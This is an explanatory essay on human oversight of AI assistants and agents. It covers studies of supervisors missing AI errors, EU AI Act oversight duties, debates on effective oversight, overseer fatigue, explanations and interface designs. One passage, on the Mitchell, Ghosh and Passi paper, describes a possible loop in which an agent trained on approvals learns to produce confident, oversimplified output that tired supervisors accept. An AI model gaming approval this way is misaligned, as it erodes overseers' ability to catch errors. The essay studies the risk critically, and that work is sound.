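Participants' skill in Python correlated with finding defects, but their experience with agents did not. This suggests that knowledge of the task mattered more than familiarity with AI. It is only indirect evidence on whether supervisors who lose track of the AI miss its errors, because someone can use agents every day and still have a poor idea of what the agents know.

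None of these studies of agents measured both what supervisors believed the agent knew and how many of its errors they missed. Endsley and Kiris came fairly close with their navigation task, but they measured awareness of the situation and the speed of decisions after a failure.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, measured both understanding and errors, though with a writing assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text whenever the writer asked. They asked 48 people who knew little about such tools to write a cover letter in 20 minutes. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had the software put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

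Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to let fewer mistakes through. That group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but its letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

Language background may also explain the result. Native English speakers made up 66.7% of the first group but only 41.7% of the second, and they may have been better at spotting the mistakes. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.082), but with only 24 people in each, it could still have affected the result. The result also went the other way in a pilot with eight people, where 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned only how to use the assistant contained errors, compared with 11% for those who had learned how it worked.

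The longer video taught people how the assistant generated text, which is different from teaching them where it fails. The analyst could understand how a language model predicts the next word without knowing that her own model overlooks amendments. In other settings, understanding a system seems to help. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to operate it.

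The department could test the link more directly by asking analysts, before they review a register, which amendments they think the assistant opened. It could then compare their answers with the log and count the wrong entries they let through. Analysts might miss more errors where their answers were wrong, but carelessness could explain both. To test whether losing track causes the missed errors, the department could show the log to a randomly chosen half of the analysts before they start and see whether they catch more errors than the other half.

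## What does the law require supervisors to understand, and which designs help them?

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Two of its articles concern what supervisors must understand. Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

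### What the AI Act requires

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things, three of which concern understanding.

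| Point in Article 14(4) | What supervisors must be able to do | What this would mean for the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour | Knowing that the assistant tends to overlook amendments, and noticing when it could not open one |
| (b) | Remain aware that people may rely too much on its output (automation bias) | Remembering, after twenty correct drafts, that the next one may be wrong |
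| (c) | Correctly interpret its output, taking account of the available tools and methods | Knowing how often the assistant is right when it claims to be 90% confident |

The other two are to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system safely.

Point (a) combines knowledge of the error boundary with situation awareness, and a supervisor can have either without the other. Point (b) requires only awareness of automation bias, and the analyst may know all about that bias and still sign a wrong draft. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider point (b) out of place, because exhaustion, low motivation and many other biases can also impair a supervisor's judgement. They also point out that Article 14(4) does not mention the system's input. This omission would matter to the analyst, who cannot tell whether to rely on "English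 law" in a draft unless she knows whether the assistant received the amendment.

The deployer's main duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious risk, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. These logs could show which files an agent opened.

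Neither article sets a test that supervisors must pass or a share of errors that they must catch. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

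- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

A tool that summarises supplier contracts probably belongs to neither group. If the same company used AI to rank job applicants, the law would very likely cover the person supervising it.

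### Can a legal duty make oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and objected that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which is what they most need to show. If people cannot, a rule that requires oversight may do harm by making a faulty system look legitimate. Suppose the analyst's department buys an assistant that misses contract amendments. The department requires her signature as a safeguard but gives her no time to open the contracts. Her manager feels reassured, the errors still get through, and she gets the blame. Green prefers institutional oversight, which would require evidence that people can supervise a system before anyone relies on them to do so.

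Sterz and colleagues reply that nobody can sensibly defend or dismiss oversight without first defining when it is effective. They propose that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. The analyst has this if she can correct the register before anyone uses it. A stop button that does not work gives her none.
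- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A target for the number of contracts signed per day could work against this.

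On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. A department therefore cannot pass the blame to an analyst who had no way of knowing that an amendment existed. People seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who supervised a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than those who had a choice.

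The conditions help identify why oversight fails and how a well-meant rule can backfire. For example, if supervisors must write a report whenever they override the system, they may work more carefully, or they may stop overriding it when they cannot easily explain their reasons.

But the definition does not fully answer Green. It requires "sufficient" causal power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given job, so a department could declare that its analysts know enough without testing them. Green's demand for evidence is therefore still reasonable, and the four conditions suggest what that evidence should cover. To test epistemic access, the department could plant errors in a set of drafts and count how many its analysts find.

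### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Even a good supervisor may get worse over time. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than anyone can read and keeps asking for approval, so supervisors get tired and start approving without looking closely. They also stop doing the underlying work, so they lose the skill and awareness they would need to judge it.

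The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, tired supervisors will reward whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. The next version then makes careful review even harder. This is plausible, but the paper does not show that it has happened.

Bainbridge's work and later research on automation support the main argument's claim that people who only monitor a process lose track of it, but the evidence of lasting damage is weaker. Some of that evidence comes from research on people who use AI for their own work, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Some comes from programmers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue. Neither shows how much skill a person loses by supervising agents for a year.

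Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. But people can adapt to some extent. Programmers in the silent-defect experiment, for example, did better in their second round.
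- **Better tools and explanations will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but argue that no interface can make up for long sessions or for a supervisor who lacks the right skills.
- **Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary.** They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Training on people's preferences would not be enough, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

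Most of their proposals would also help a supervisor who was merely bored or rushed, so the proposals do not depend on the strongest version of their argument. The paper tests none of the proposals. The table lists some of them, with the evidence for each.

| Proposal | Who would act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Have supervisors record their own answer before they see the AI's | Developer | Tested with AI advice, with mixed results |
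| Let supervisors choose whether and when to see the AI's answer | Developer | The paper cites an earlier experiment on AI advice |
| Ask what an approval assumes before accepting it | Developer | Tested in a similar form on AI plans, with unclear results |
| Stop the agent before consequential steps | Developer | Tested in a related form, on 16 users of a spreadsheet agent |
| Track whether supervisors disagree less as they tire | Both | Based on research into clinicians' responses to computer alerts, not on agents |
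| Track whether supervisors ask for more information when stakes rise | Both | New and untested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as supervisors tire | Both | New and untested |
| Train supervisors on the kinds of errors to expect | Deployer | Lessons about an AI's errors helped in some experiments but not in others |
| Rotate supervisors between tasks, or between work with and without AI | Deployer | Based partly on a 1996 study of older automation |
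| Give oversight to someone who does not benefit from approval | Deployer | Argued from theory |

The table omits a drawback of tracking supervisors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. An analyst who knew her department timed her reviews might simply leave each contract open for longer.

### Explanations

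Having an AI explain its output may not help the supervisors who must interpret it, because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing as well as a right one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions relied more on the right predictions than on the wrong ones. Adding explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people's decisions did not become more accurate.

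*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a slightly better result. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, people relied on the AI appropriately 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points more often with explanations, depending on how the experiment presented the advice. According to the paper, this doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. They mostly made people more willing to follow advice, which helped when it was correct.

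The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the reasoning test for applicants to American law schools.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
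| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answers therefore did worse than the AI alone. Those who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, but still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

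This experiment may have turned out so differently because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five earlier studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If the analyst's assistant quotes clause 3 of the second amendment and links to the page, she can check the clause in a minute, but if it writes a smooth paragraph about why English law probably applies, she still has to search the file.

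Sources have a similar advantage. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. But sources help only if people open them, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. A link to the second amendment also wouldn't help if a third had replaced it, so the assistant should list every amendment it found.

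The AI could also present evidence without recommending an answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Miller that a system should give the evidence for and against each possible outcome. The analyst would see the clause that chose New York law and the one that chose English law, so she would at least know that they conflicted, and she would decide for herself which prevails.

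### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An interface can also make people think before they accept an answer, using features that designers call cognitive forcing functions. These include asking for the person's own decision first, delaying the AI's answer and requiring a response to a question. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, though people often found the most effective designs the most frustrating.

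Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

Deciding first also protects people less when they are unsure of their decision. In the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered first, but an assistant that had been wrong every time still persuaded unsure participants 61% of the time. In a separate experiment, very confident participants who had learned that the assistant was consistently wrong were much harder to persuade. The two experiments did not test confidence directly, but they suggest that the analyst would benefit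 more from recording the governing law first than from recording her guess about damages under English law.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing functions on the plans that many AI systems now write before starting a task. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft from GPT-4o, and three of the five contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

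The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group most often. The difference was statistically significant but small (Cramér's *V* = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most. However, the assumptions group did not do significantly better than the group that answered no questions, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to add such questions.

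A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumptions group had lower odds of accurate feedback than the group without questions (odds ratio 0.45), even though its raw accuracy was higher. The analysis also reversed the raw difference between tasks with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy the wrong way round. If they did, the questions worked better than the raw comparison suggests, but otherwise the questions may have made feedback less accurate.

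The questions did not significantly increase participants' reported mental effort. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, even though the group that received them accepted the most faulty work. A supplier that chose a design by asking its customers would probably have picked the wrong one.

Forcing functions also take time. Suppose the analyst needs five minutes to find the governing law in a contract herself. Doing this for all forty contracts before she opened the register would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and remove most of the reason for using the assistant. She could instead do it for eight contracts chosen at random, which would take 40 minutes. She would catch fewer errors, but she would keep up the skill and learn roughly how often the assistant is wrong.

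### Showing what an agent is doing

For a long task, a supervisor may need to see the agent's progress as well as its answer, but more information is not enough by itself. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed their new display around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions instead of a long list of steps. The display should have helped people catch errors like the estimated youth price at the aquarium, yet it made them faster without making them much more accurate.

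*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which draws on an analysis of users' accounts of failures and a later user study, also concludes that making an agent's behaviour visible does not ensure effective oversight. It recommends building the interface around the user's "mandate", meaning how she expects the agent to carry out the task. The analyst might expect the agent to read every amendment before recording the governing law, and to leave the entry blank if a file is missing. The register could then show whether the agent had met these conditions for each contract, so that she would no longer have to work it out from hundreds of actions.

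Another approach is to involve the supervisor while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested Pista, an agent that divides its work into steps that users can inspect and change. Pista records each decision in the spreadsheet's cells. Sixteen people used both Pista and an ordinary agent. With Pista, they found errors that the researchers believe a review at the end would have missed. Taking part also affected how well they understood the task. The researchers conclude that oversight requires active participation in decisions, rather than better reviews afterwards.

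That is a strong conclusion to draw from 16 people. Participation would also keep the analyst from going to lunch while the agent worked through the folder. To limit interruptions, she could have the agent stop only when it found two clauses that specified different governing laws, or could not open a file. But it would not stop if it missed the amendment, so the software should check the agent's log against the list of files in the folder and flag any contract whose amendment the agent did not open.
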